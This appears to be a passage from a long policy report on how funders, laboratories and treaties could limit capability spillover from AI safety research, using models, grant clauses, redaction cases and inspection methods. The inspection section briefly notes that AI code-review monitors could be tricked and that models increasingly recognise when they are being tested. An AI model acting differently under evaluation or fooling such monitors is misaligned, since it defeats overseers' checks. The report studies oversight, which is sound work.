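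Expected days hide another difficulty, which is that projects may succeed or fail together. Suppose each of the 200 projects has a 20% chance of adoption and is worth 10 days if that happens. The average total is 400 days in all three of these cases:

- If laboratories decide on each method separately, the total will usually be between about 290 and 510 days.
- If they adopt either all of the methods or none, there is an 80% chance of no acceleration and a 20% chance of 2,000 days.
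- If the decisions have a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation of the total is about 260 days, compared with 57 if they are independent.

Some correlation is likely, because methods built for the same kind of model become useful or obsolete together. If 2,000 days would do more than five times as much harm as 400, a limit on the average misses most of the danger. The funder could also require, for instance, at most a 5% chance that the total exceeds some larger number.

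### Three zones

Reviewing 200 projects carefully would cost a lot, and most of them probably have very little spillover. A funder could borrow Britain's idea of two cut-offs with a zone of judgement between them. With a budget of 30 days a year, the scheme might look like this (the numbers are again invented):

| Expected acceleration | Decision |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 days | Automatic approval |
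| 0.05 to 5 days | Review of benefits, costs and what remains in the budget |
| More than 5 days | Refusal, unless an outside panel grants an exception |

If 180 projects fell in the lowest zone, they would use at most 9 days of the budget. The other 20 could share 21 days, or about one day each. Automatic approvals have to count towards the total, because otherwise nothing would limit how much they could add up to. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's radiation policy had the same gap.

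No benchmark could show whether a project's capability gain was below 0.05 days, since detecting even a 10-day gain might take about 90,000 questions. Automatic approval would therefore have to depend on the kind of project and the past effects of similar projects. The FDA's cut-off for untested packaging chemicals works similarly.

In the middle zone, reviewers could test a project against the full range of published estimates instead of picking one. A 2-day project that lowers the risk by more than 0.19 points passes under all of them, and one that lowers it by less than 0.017 points fails under all of them. Between those figures, the decision depends on whose forecast the reviewers believe, and they should say so.

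### What spillover does in Gan's model

Gan's model shows how spillover might affect a rule for a whole laboratory. It follows one company for the 18 months between AI that can automate software engineering and AI that surpasses top experts at virtually everything. At the start, the company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. These shares are assumptions, though the safety share is not far from Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026.

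A regulator can move compute into safety research from either of the other two uses. It looks for the split with the lowest probability of catastrophe that costs customers no more than a set amount of service and delays no capability milestone by more than 12 months. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge S, which multiplies the danger at every later moment by e^(−S), so knowledge that arrives early does more good.

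Capabilities advance in proportion to the square root of the compute devoted to them. In the versions with spillover, each unit of safety compute also counts as a fifth of a unit of capability research. The speed of progress, relative to its speed under the starting shares, is therefore:

√((x + 0.2s) / (x₀ + 0.2s₀))

Here x and s are the shares for capability and safety research, and x₀ and s₀ are their starting values. The AI Futures Project assumed the same one-fifth when it estimated the effects of the compute shares it proposed, but neither figure was measured.

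Suppose the regulator raises the safety share from 5% to 14.5% and takes all of the extra compute from customers. In the model, progress becomes about 1.8% faster and the dangerous period ends about six days early. The probability of catastrophe is 58.7%, compared with 58.1% for the same rule without spillover. This 0.6-point difference is equivalent to roughly 3 points per month of acceleration, which is close to the highest estimate in the earlier table, as expected because the model uses the same forecast. The starting shares give a 75% probability of catastrophe, so the extra safety research lowers the risk far more than its spillover raises it.

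Gan then considered a regulator that must fix the shares before it knows how safety research works. The model has 13 possible versions of the technology. In some, safety research is less productive or its results carry over poorly to stronger models, and three include spillover. The regulator picks the rule with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much higher the probability of catastrophe is than it would have been under the best rule chosen with full knowledge.

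Under the standard assumptions, the regret was at most 0.28 points in the ten versions without spillover. Spillover raised it to 5.9 points in the main case. When Gan changed other assumptions in 12 ways, the regret from spillover was between 7.2 and 10.7 points.

Those figures mostly measure a missed opportunity rather than damage done by spillover. In this model, spillover reduces the service that customers lose under a safety rule, because faster progress gives them better models sooner and they get the compute that capability research no longer needs. The regulator had allowed for a larger loss and could have used the difference for more safety research. In the simplest version with spillover, a regulator who knew about it could have reduced the probability of catastrophe to about 53.2%, which is lower than the best result without spillover.

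This also explains why knowing whether spillover exists is more valuable than knowing how productive safety research is. Learning about spillover would cut the worst regret in the main case from 5.9 points to zero, because it changes which rules the regulator can use. Learning whether safety research was unproductive would leave the worst regret at 5.9, because the regulator would choose about as much safety research as the service limit allowed either way.

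A grant-maker can't take over that ranking directly. It has no allowance of customer service to use, and it can't work out the break-even point without knowing how productive a project is. Still, the model gives a good reason to study the spillover of whole kinds of safety research before writing rules about compute, although it assumes the regulator gets the answer free and without error.

These percentages all come from one scenario. Gan writes that they "show what that example's judgments imply; they are not estimates." The model has a single laboratory, no rival that responds to the rules, and usually no danger after the 18 months or so. In the version where the danger continues at full strength afterwards, the probability of catastrophe under the same rule is 99%.

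### Objections to naming a number

The most obvious objection is that the probabilities are guesses, and the elevenfold range among a handful of forecasts supports it. The AI Futures Project accepts that risk assessment is subjective, and expects companies to press assessors to find their systems safe. But a funder who leaves out the number is still guessing, because approving a project means accepting its spillover, whatever that turns out to be. Since the estimates are so uncertain, a small difference between two of them should never decide a case.

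People can also trust a number more than the evidence for it justifies. Those who see a limit of 2.4 days will tend to assume that somebody measured something, and they may keep using the limit long after the forecast behind it is out of date. Some American agencies treated the one-in-a-million figure as authoritative even though they could not document its origin. A funder could guard against this by publishing the range and its sources next to the limit, and by giving the limit an expiry date.

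AI developers seldom have this problem, because few have defined a tolerable level of risk precisely enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the policies in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. By its standard, a proper risk tolerance gives the probability and severity of the harm a company will accept. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining one. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without conditions an outsider could check. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification, and that several judged their risks relative to their competitors', which could let standards slip across the industry.

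The scores cover written commitments, so a company might behave better or worse than its policy suggests. The policies also deal with dangerous models, not with spillover from safety research. But a company that hasn't decided how much total risk it will accept has no total to divide among its projects. It would have to use the break-even method or take a total from someone outside the company.

The most serious objection is probably that the people exposed to the risk have not agreed to any of these numbers. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over decisions that belong to the public. It mainly discusses military systems and critical infrastructure. It says these groups cite an arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify looser limits than engineers apply to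 other dangerous technology.

They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only estimate the risk, and society should then decide how much to accept. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the ordinary risks of daily life. By comparison, if the catastrophe in the break-even example killed everyone, one project with 2 days of spillover would add about 330 expected deaths per million. The project's safety benefit might outweigh that, but the people at risk would have to trust its own supporters' judgment that it did.

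Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing about the effect of worrying over existential risk, since the AI Futures Project shares that worry and wants companies to slow down because of it. Still, in the project's example, a government would accept a 40% chance of losing control of AI based on a few forecasters' judgement, and hardly anyone outside the field has had a say in that. A spillover limit written only by safety researchers would have the same problem. Better measurements alone would not fix it, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned when Congress cancelled its radiation policy.

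## Writing a limit into grants and publication decisions

A funder that has chosen a limit must still write it into the grant agreement and check whether the grantee keeps to it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tried something similar with a grant that, in 2016, was paying EcoHealth Alliance, a research charity, to study bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Some of the experiments made hybrid viruses, and the grant required the researchers to stop and tell NIH immediately if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as its parent virus.

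In one experiment, mice infected with a hybrid virus became sicker than mice infected with the parent virus. NIH told Congress in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in 2018, and that the figures measured viral genetic material, not viral growth. EcoHealth also filed its next annual report almost two years late, and NIH did little to follow up. (NIH has said that these viruses were too different from the one behind Covid-19 to have been its source.) The grant set a clear numerical limit, but NIH and EcoHealth disagreed about which measurement it applied to, and nobody was checking whether it was met.

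### What AI safety funders ask for now

The Cooperative AI Foundation and the US National Science Foundation have both excluded some capability work from calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy discouraged capability work in some research areas and invited it in another. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't mention capability work in its research goals, and none of the four organizations gives a numerical limit.

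The clearest exclusion is in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics*, part of a call for research on the safety of interacting AI agents. The foundation won't fund a project, "regardless of framing", if it mainly produces better task performance and treats safety as an afterthought. Reviewers can apply this rule without measuring anything. But a project that was mainly about safety could pass even if it also cut training costs by 10%, because the rule doesn't limit side effects.

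The National Science Foundation took a similar approach in 2023 with Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme partly funded by Open Philanthropy. The programme excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly by raising standard performance scores, such as accuracy. This rule prevents applicants from presenting ordinary competence as safety, but it would allow a study of a model's internal workings even if the findings later helped people design stronger models.

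Open Philanthropy, which now goes by the name Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research through Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025). The call has no clause on capability spillover. The detailed criteria, in Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), touch on the subject in several places:

- For jailbreak research, it wanted cases in which a model competently pursues a forbidden goal. It expected simple mistakes to disappear as developers made models more capable.
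- For research on making models reason in readable language, it asked applicants to go further than companies already had an incentive to go.
- For interpretability, it welcomed methods of getting the best possible performance out of a model during tests. It noted that strong versions could work as "capability augmentation".

The first two conditions direct money away from work that companies would do anyway. The third makes spillover more likely, but there is a good safety reason for it because a test that underestimates a model's abilities could miss a danger.

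The UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* describes the goals of the Alignment Project, a British government grant programme. Projects should either prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions or design systems that don't attempt them. Neither goal includes a condition about capabilities.

The Center for AI Safety has contributed more through research than through grant rules. Ren and colleagues, many of whom work there, define AI safety as a set of research goals that researchers can empirically separate from general capability advances. A funder could require the work it supports to meet that definition.

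### From application to final report

The applicant should estimate the spillover first. Open Philanthropy asked for a 300-word expression of interest before inviting full proposals, and the estimate would fit better in the full proposal. It should cover the expected saving in training compute, who might adopt the method, and who else is working on something similar. An x-risk sheet can supply the reasoning, but the funder also needs a figure. Most applicants could write one line explaining why their project belongs to a low-spillover category.

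Someone else should then estimate the same thing before seeing the applicant's figure. If the two estimates differ by more than a factor of three, say, the applicant and the checker should work out why. Few people are available to do these checks. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year and fund dozens or hundreds of people. A grantmaker handling 100 grants a year has about two working days for each. But if only 20 of 200 projects need a careful check, and each check takes two days, one part-time reviewer could do them in 40 days.

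The grant agreement then has to name the test, the limit and what happens next. Here is a sample clause for a project on a new training method, with invented numbers.

1. The Grantee expects the method to save 1% of training compute. The limit is 3%.
2. After 6 and 12 months, and before publication, the Grantee will train five models with the method and five without it at each of the two sizes in Schedule A. The Grantee will compare how well they predict the text in Schedule B.
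3. The method is within the limit if the whole 95% confidence interval for the saving is below 3% at both sizes.
4. Otherwise, the Grantee will tell the Funder within 5 working days and keep the method inside the project while the Funder decides what to do. If the Funder takes longer than 30 working days, the Grantee may publish.
5. The Grantee may appeal to three people who have no financial ties to the Funder, the Grantee or an AI developer. They have 40 working days to rule, and the Grantee will keep the method private until they do.
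6. The Funder will pay for the tests on top of the grant, and will pay salaries during any delay.
7. The Funder will publish its decision and reasons, leaving out details that would help others copy the method.

The 3% limit equals the compute saving in the earlier monitoring example, which produced 2 expected days of acceleration. The clause limits the compute saving instead of the days of acceleration because the grantee can measure the saving but has little control over adoption.

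The number of training runs can determine whether a method passes. Suppose chance differences between runs have a standard deviation equivalent to 1% of compute. With three models of each kind, a measured saving of 1% would have an interval from about −1.3% to 3.3%, so a fairly harmless method would fail. With five of each, the interval would be about −0.5% to 2.5%, and the method would pass.

When a project exceeds the limit, the funder should decide what to do next rather than end it automatically. If the safety benefit has turned out larger than expected, the funder could accept the extra spillover and subtract it from its annual budget. It could instead pay for a version without the part that saves compute, restrict publication, or stop the work. A funder has the most influence before it has paid the full grant, so it should withhold part of the money until the final test.

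This clause wouldn't work for most interpretability research, which doesn't produce a new training method to compare with a baseline. The funder could instead ask a model designer to read the paper before publication and say whether they would use its findings.

A public record would help funders learn which kinds of project have little spillover. But announcing that a particular method saved 8% of training compute would alert every laboratory to that method. One compromise is to publish totals for each kind of project every year, and individual results a couple of years later.

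### Publish, delay, redact or share privately

Full publication lets other safety researchers find mistakes and build on the work, but it also lets anyone use the capability gain. The alternatives reduce this spillover only under certain conditions, and each has a drawback for safety.

Delaying publication removes most of the counterfactual spillover if a rival team is about to make the same discovery, but very little if nobody else will make it for years. During the delay, people who could have used the safety method have to do without it.

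Redaction works when the safety finding and the capability gain are in separate parts of the paper. A team could publish evidence that its monitor catches dangerous actions but leave out the trick that made training cheaper. The omission would make the result harder for others to reproduce.

Biologists tried to combine redaction with private sharing in 2011, after two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets. A federal advisory board recommended publishing the conclusions without the full methods, while the government looked for a way to send the details to scientists who needed them. Officials still had no system for doing this by March 2012, when the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and supported publication. Both papers came out with their methods that year.

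Private sharing is even harder for AI research than for research on dangerous viruses. With a virus, the main worry is that the details will reach a terrorist or a careless laboratory. Capability spillover comes mostly from adoption by the leading AI companies, which are also the most obvious recipients of a new safety method. Sharing the method only with them could produce most of the acceleration while excluding independent safety researchers. Evaluators and government institutes are better recipients if they can use the method without passing it on.

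In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, began keeping results from its new research directions private unless it specifically decided to release them. Its director at the time, Nate Soares, wanted researchers to follow ideas without worrying about whether each one was safe to publish. He acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to get feedback and attract new people. Two years later MIRI announced that the research had made less progress than it had hoped. Secrecy may have had little to do with that, but it kept outsiders from correcting the work or learning much from its failure.

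In 2022 Conjecture adopted a policy that sorted information into three levels. Public information could go to anyone, private information to a defined group, and secret information only to named people. This policy is less sweeping than MIRI's and probably suits a funder better. If 180 of 200 projects have negligible spillover, secrecy by default would hide those 180 to control the other 20.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

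METR's recent assessment of Anthropic combined private sharing with redaction. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic gave METR internal training metrics, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff between August and October 2026. METR chose the methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. When the assessment was published in November, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

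In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so its general approach is to give evaluators private access and let them publish their conclusions. An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), went more smoothly. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, perhaps because they had seen much less that it wanted to protect.

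The redactions did not remove the main conclusion of the November assessment. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, a practice funders would do well to copy. The table lets readers see how much is missing, though METR says they must still rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

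Redaction causes the most trouble when a result is close to a limit. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the company might already have crossed its early warning threshold. A public record of spillover should therefore give the confidence interval as well as whether the limit was crossed.

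The British Parliament is now testing whether private sharing can fill the gap. Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full assessment. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying the missing material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), under the same title, asked that day for a confidential copy by 11 December. He thought the refusal added to concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

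Anthropic's reason for the redactions is believable, because a rival that learned how to double its rate of improvement would probably do so. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered. Legislators don't build AI models, so the worry about helping competitors is a weak argument against giving a legislative committee a confidential copy, unless the company expects a leak.

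Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, so evaluators are not yet checking companies against an agreed standard. Cotra argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. The same is true of standards for spillover. If a grantee wants to redact results, somebody who doesn't benefit from the secrecy should approve each redaction.

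### What biology funders do

American policy on dual-use biological research has most of the parts that a spillover rule would need. It began in 2012 with two lists, one of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins and one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a disease more transmissible. Reviewers looked more closely at a government-funded project only if it involved something from both lists. They then judged whether the results could easily be misused to do serious harm.

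Under rules that took effect in 2015, universities had to set up review committees, agree with the funding agency on a plan to reduce the risk, and let scientists appeal. A university that broke the rules could lose its federal funding. A new policy in May 2024 covered many more pathogens and nine experimental outcomes. It also created a second category for work that might make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. Such work needed approval from the government department funding it.

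These policies all use categories, rather than a numerical level of risk, to decide which projects need expert judgement. This takes much less work than measuring the risk of every project. An AI funder could combine a list of methods, such as new model designs, data selection and reinforcement learning, with a list of outcomes, such as cheaper training or longer independent work by agents. The lists would go out of date faster than a list of pathogens, and they might not include a new method. The funder should revise them every year and let reviewers flag projects that the lists miss.

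The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. The order also required agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the new policy was ready, and allowed them to bar violators from federal life-science grants for up to five years. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. By then NIH had reportedly suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year.

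Supporters of the order fairly complained that earlier reviews relied heavily on scientists and funding officials to identify risky work themselves. But severe penalties and an unsettled definition give researchers a reason to avoid any work that might fall under it, including work on treatments. An AI funder that wants to tighten its spillover limit should have the new wording ready first, and should normally let existing grants finish under the terms their holders signed.

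### How a limit fails

The easiest way to evade a limit is to describe capability work as safety work. An applicant might promise better alignment and offer MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations graded by another model, as evidence. Ren and colleagues found that MT-Bench scores correlated 79.8% with training compute, so the applicant could probably deliver the improvement by training a larger model. The funder can make this harder by choosing the safety test itself and giving credit only for differential progress.

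A strict limit can also penalize honest applicants. If two applicants propose the same method, and one predicts a 2% compute saving while the other predicts none, the second looks safer. A funder should therefore be more lenient about spillover that an applicant predicted than about spillover that the funder finds in its own tests. Applicants can still take a rejected project to a funder with no such clause, unless funders agree on common terms.

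Reviewers may share the applicants' interests, because the people who understand a method best often work on similar methods, hope to use it, or expect to apply for a job at a company that would use it. Open Philanthropy told applicants that its list of research areas was biased toward subjects its evaluators already knew. This bias is hard to avoid, but it makes a second reviewer from another field more valuable.

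Recusal helps less with spillover decisions than in ordinary grant-making, because a spillover decision can affect every leading AI company at once. A reviewer employed by any of them would have to stay out of nearly all such decisions. ARIA, the British government's research funder, faced a conflict involving a single company in 2026, when its chair, Matt Clifford, took a job at Anthropic. Clifford resigned within days of the job becoming public but stayed on for a transition period. Britain's science minister told Parliament that Clifford had to stay out of decisions that might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, and that ARIA could not agree any partnership with the company while Clifford remained (McDonald, 2026).

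Small groups are likely to bear most of the cost. Suppose training one model for the specimen test costs $200 at the smaller size and $2,000 at the larger. Ten models at each size would cost $22,000, and two rounds would cost $44,000. Open Philanthropy's grants typically ranged from $50,000 to $5 million, so the tests would use 88% of the smallest grant and less than 1% of the largest. The specimen clause therefore requires the funder to pay for the tests separately.

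Even if a funder pays for tests, a doctoral student who has to wait months to publish may lose credit for the discovery or miss a job opportunity, while a company, which needs no grant, can use the same idea privately. Funders could reduce the harm by confirming the date of the discovery in writing, telling employers that the student has completed the work, and keeping any delay short.

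## Enforcing a limit inside laboratories and by law

Funders can't block an AI company's research by refusing to pay for it, because the company pays for it itself, and it often keeps the results private. Its staff know which experiments made a model more capable, but a regulator sees the finished model, sometimes months later, and mostly has to rely on the company's account of how it became so capable. Because so much of the work makes models both safer and more capable, the company can also describe it in whichever way is legally advantageous.

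### Publication instead of classification

The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find it very difficult to separate safety research from capability research, so its proposal tries to make the separation unnecessary. Each leading American company would have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave up to 5% for capability research. The company could meet the safety requirement by donating computing power to safety nonprofits. The project's forecasters are confident about imposing strict limits once AI can fully automate software engineering, but they disagree about whether to start sooner. Their median estimates for when AI will reach that point range from 2027 to 2030.

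The 70% share keeps money coming in while leaving the company fewer chips for developing new models. But a company could get around the limit by "serving" a friendly firm that used its models to generate training data and then sold the data back. To prevent this, the forecasters would bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. Auditors would have about as much access as an employee and would check how the company used its chips.

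For the safety share, auditors would mainly check that the company had published the results and the code. Having to publish would give the company little reason to label capability research as safety research. Suppose an experiment costs $10 million in computing power and would give the company a $30 million advantage if it kept the result secret. If it has to publish, its rivals get the same improvement for free and most of the advantage disappears. Outsiders could also read the published work and notice flagrant cheating.

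Publishing capability findings gives companies less reason to produce them, but it also spreads the ones they do produce. If publication cut the number of findings by two thirds but let three companies instead of one use each finding, the industry would gain about as much as before. Foreign companies could also read the findings. This is one reason the forecasters would make only safety research public under an American law but favour publishing all AI research under an international agreement.

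They assume that safety research taking 25% of a company's computing power would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent directly on capability research. Capability research would get 5%, so spillover from safety research would account for half of the computing power effectively advancing capabilities. The table shows how much this spillover matters if the speed of progress rises with the square root of computing power, as in Gan's model, and customers get 70% of the computing power in both cases.

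| Safety share | Left for capabilities | Speed-up from the assumed spillover | Speed-up if all "safety" work were really capability work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 2% | 10% |
| 25% | 5% | 41% | 145% |

A tight limit on capability research thus makes spillover from safety research much more important. This is why the forecasters would start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough to be acceptable even if companies wasted all of it on capabilities. They would adjust the publication rules until the research seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress, and only then raise the share towards 25%. They don't say how much capability progress would be too much, which is what anyone setting a spillover threshold has to decide.

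Requiring publication may make safety research less relevant. A company that had to publish all its code might test a new monitor on an old model, because testing it on the newest one would reveal how that model works. The monitor could then fail on the model people use. The forecasters would allow some exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design, and researchers could ask the auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would still ensure that any capability progress was made public.

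Forced publication is the opposite of a grant clause that keeps a method private when it exceeds a spillover limit. It reduces a company's incentive to look for capability gains, while secrecy limits the damage from a gain somebody has already found. A law with both rules would need to specify which one applies to a large accidental gain, since publishing the gain would make it available to every developer.

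### Letting auditors estimate the gain

The AI Futures Project also describes an alternative that it considers about as promising. A company could keep its safety research private, and auditors would verify that the computing power went to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by building any capability findings into its best models. The government would adjust the required safety share according to the size of that gain.

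Suppose the government would tolerate spillover equal to 5% of a company's computing power. At the assumed spillover rate of one fifth, it could require the company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety research. If auditors found that the true rate was two fifths, spillover would be 10%, and the government would have to cut the requirement to 12.5% to return to the limit. That would halve the safety research, so it would be better to look first for the few projects causing most of the spillover.

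This alternative comes closest to enforcing a spillover threshold, and it lets researchers work on the newest models. But it requires the judgement that publication was meant to avoid. The auditors would need to understand the company's training methods nearly as well as its own engineers do, and to estimate the value of combinations nobody had tried. The company would also have a strong incentive to call a finding minor.

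The same forecasters separately propose limiting which AI systems can help with AI research, perhaps to models that finished training at least nine months earlier. An exemption for safety research would give safety teams better tools, but companies could then relabel other work as safety research to get access to newer models. The forecasters suggest confining all safety research to the published share, so that a company could not claim the exemption for private work.

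### The draft treaty's "materially advance" test

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose restricting research directly. They want a worldwide halt, led by the United States and China, until people know how to build superintelligent AI safely. Their draft treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval for runs above 10²².

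Limits on training would not stay effective for long without limits on research. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take 10²², and anyone could train it without asking permission.

Article VIII therefore restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the treaty harder to verify. It covers methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose models or dramatically reduce the computing power needed to train them. It also covers better AI chips and ways of training outside monitored buildings. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, stays legal if it does not advance general abilities.

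"Materially", "significantly" and "dramatically" leave room for small gains, but the draft defines none of them numerically. Scher and colleagues made the training limits numerical because, as they write elsewhere, numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words. Their commentary on Article VIII is also stricter than the article. It would prohibit all research that might make AI systems more efficient to train or more capable, which is close to a ban on any capability gain. A safety method that saved 3% of training compute would probably be legal under the article but illegal under the commentary.

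A Research Controls division, with a representative from each country, would sort restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and make it available for the division to review. They would have to prevent prohibited research, and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. Researchers could ask the division where the boundary lay. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could move the boundary at once for 30 days. Keeping the change after that would require approval from the Executive Council, where the United States and China would each have a veto. The boundary would be much easier to change than the Delaney Clause, which only Congress could relax, but two rival governments would have to agree on every lasting change.

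Article VIII classifies research by its effect on capabilities, so a safety purpose would not by itself make a method legal. An interpretability study that changed no model would probably be allowed, but a safety method that halved the cost of training probably would not. The technical body could permit otherwise restricted training runs for safety evaluations. It would also keep a list of approved techniques, and training runs above 10²² operations could use only those. A new way of training models to refuse dangerous requests would therefore have to be approved before anyone could try it in a run above that threshold.

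Under the draft, each government would also set up a secure way for researchers to report accidental restricted discoveries. Safety researchers would need this more than most, because their capability gains are often side effects. It would work only if researchers could report a discovery without facing the penalties for making it.

### How inspectors could check

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways for governments to check whether anyone is breaking such a ban. Several could also help enforce a spillover limit, although Scher designed them for research that is illegal at any scale.

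Pre-registration would require researchers to submit their plans before starting. Scher expects it mainly to prevent accidental violations and to make it harder for deliberate violators to plead ignorance. Research outcomes are hard to predict, so an approved plan is a poor guide to eventual spillover. But it would record what the team expected, which auditors could compare with the result.

Pre-publication review comes too late to stop a company from using its own discovery. It would do more to control spillover from universities, whose methods usually reach AI companies through published papers. But computer scientists often develop code in public, and they would have to stop doing so for risky subjects.

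Resident auditors can see research before it leaves the laboratory. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at American nuclear power plants since 1978, and Scher proposes something similar for AI organisations likely to do banned research. A nuclear inspector can compare a reactor with its approved design, but an auditor looking at a new training method has no such document and must judge what the method might do. Scher thinks AI systems could read most of the code and report only possible violations, which would save labour and protect trade secrets. Inspectors would then have to check that the system had read the right code and that nobody had tricked it.

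Inspectors could also test models for unexplained gains. Under a treaty that froze both research and computing power, a sudden improvement would suggest a violation. Even then, Scher says a test result could justify only further investigation, because researchers cannot predict well how much a given input improves a model, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Outside a freeze, the method is nearly useless for detecting spillover, because a laboratory's models improve every month anyway and inspectors could not separate ten days' worth of progress due to one safety project from the other improvements.

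Another of Scher's suggestions, having inspectors review the code for large training runs, may suit spillover better. The inspectors would look for new methods relevant to frontier AI, which would catch spillover when a leading company adopts a safety finding. Auditors could then ask the company to train small models with and without the method.

None of this would detect a small team working in secret. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 improvements used to pretrain two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half needed less hardware than eight H100s, a common AI chip from Nvidia. Eight H100s cost roughly $250,000 in 2025. The researchers who introduced the Transformer used eight older chips with less than a tenth of the computing power of a single H100.

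Those figures cover only the experiments in the published papers, not failed attempts or later tests at larger scale. Barnett also notes that the hardware used to develop new improvements was roughly doubling every year, and would reach about 1,000 H100s for a typical improvement by 2028. The study covers neither reinforcement learning nor the private methods of companies such as OpenAI. Still, it shows that a safety team's computing power does not limit how much spillover the team can produce. Lawmakers could exempt small projects to save paperwork, but they should not assume that those projects' discoveries will be small.

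### What American law allows

The First Amendment's protection of free speech would make it hard for the US government to stop researchers from publishing a capability gain. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, an order that blocks publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such an order. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

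The closest court case to one about dangerous research is *United States v. The Progressive*. In 1979 the magazine planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, based on public sources and interviews. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. A federal judge temporarily blocked the article. The government dropped the case later that year after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the law was constitutional.

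If a court hesitated to block publication of material about the hydrogen bomb, it would be very unlikely to block a paper that might bring advanced AI two days closer. The government would have a better chance of blocking a method that let a small group train a catastrophically dangerous model, but that case would rest on a specific danger, and few safety projects come anywhere near it.

Governments have more freedom to regulate conduct than speech. A law that restricted large training runs or required companies to let auditors in would be easier to defend than one that required permission to publish. It would also cover spillover inside companies, which a ban on publication would not.

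Governments can also attach conditions to public money or publicly owned computing power. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that the government can define what its grants pay for but cannot use them to control what recipients say elsewhere. Conditions on speech within a funded project can also be struck down, as in 1991, when a federal court rejected a clause that required Stanford University to get approval from the National Institutes of Health before publishing preliminary results about an artificial heart device. An American agency that copied the publication delays in a private funder's contract could face the same challenge, although private funders would not, because the First Amendment restricts only the government.

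Compulsory publication raises a different legal problem because it destroys trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it reveals them after promising confidentiality. The government owed nothing for data that Monsanto had submitted in exchange for permission to sell its products, knowing that the law allowed disclosure. The AI Futures Project's rule would therefore be legally safer if Congress announced it in advance, applied it only to future research and offered companies something in return, such as a licence.

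### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

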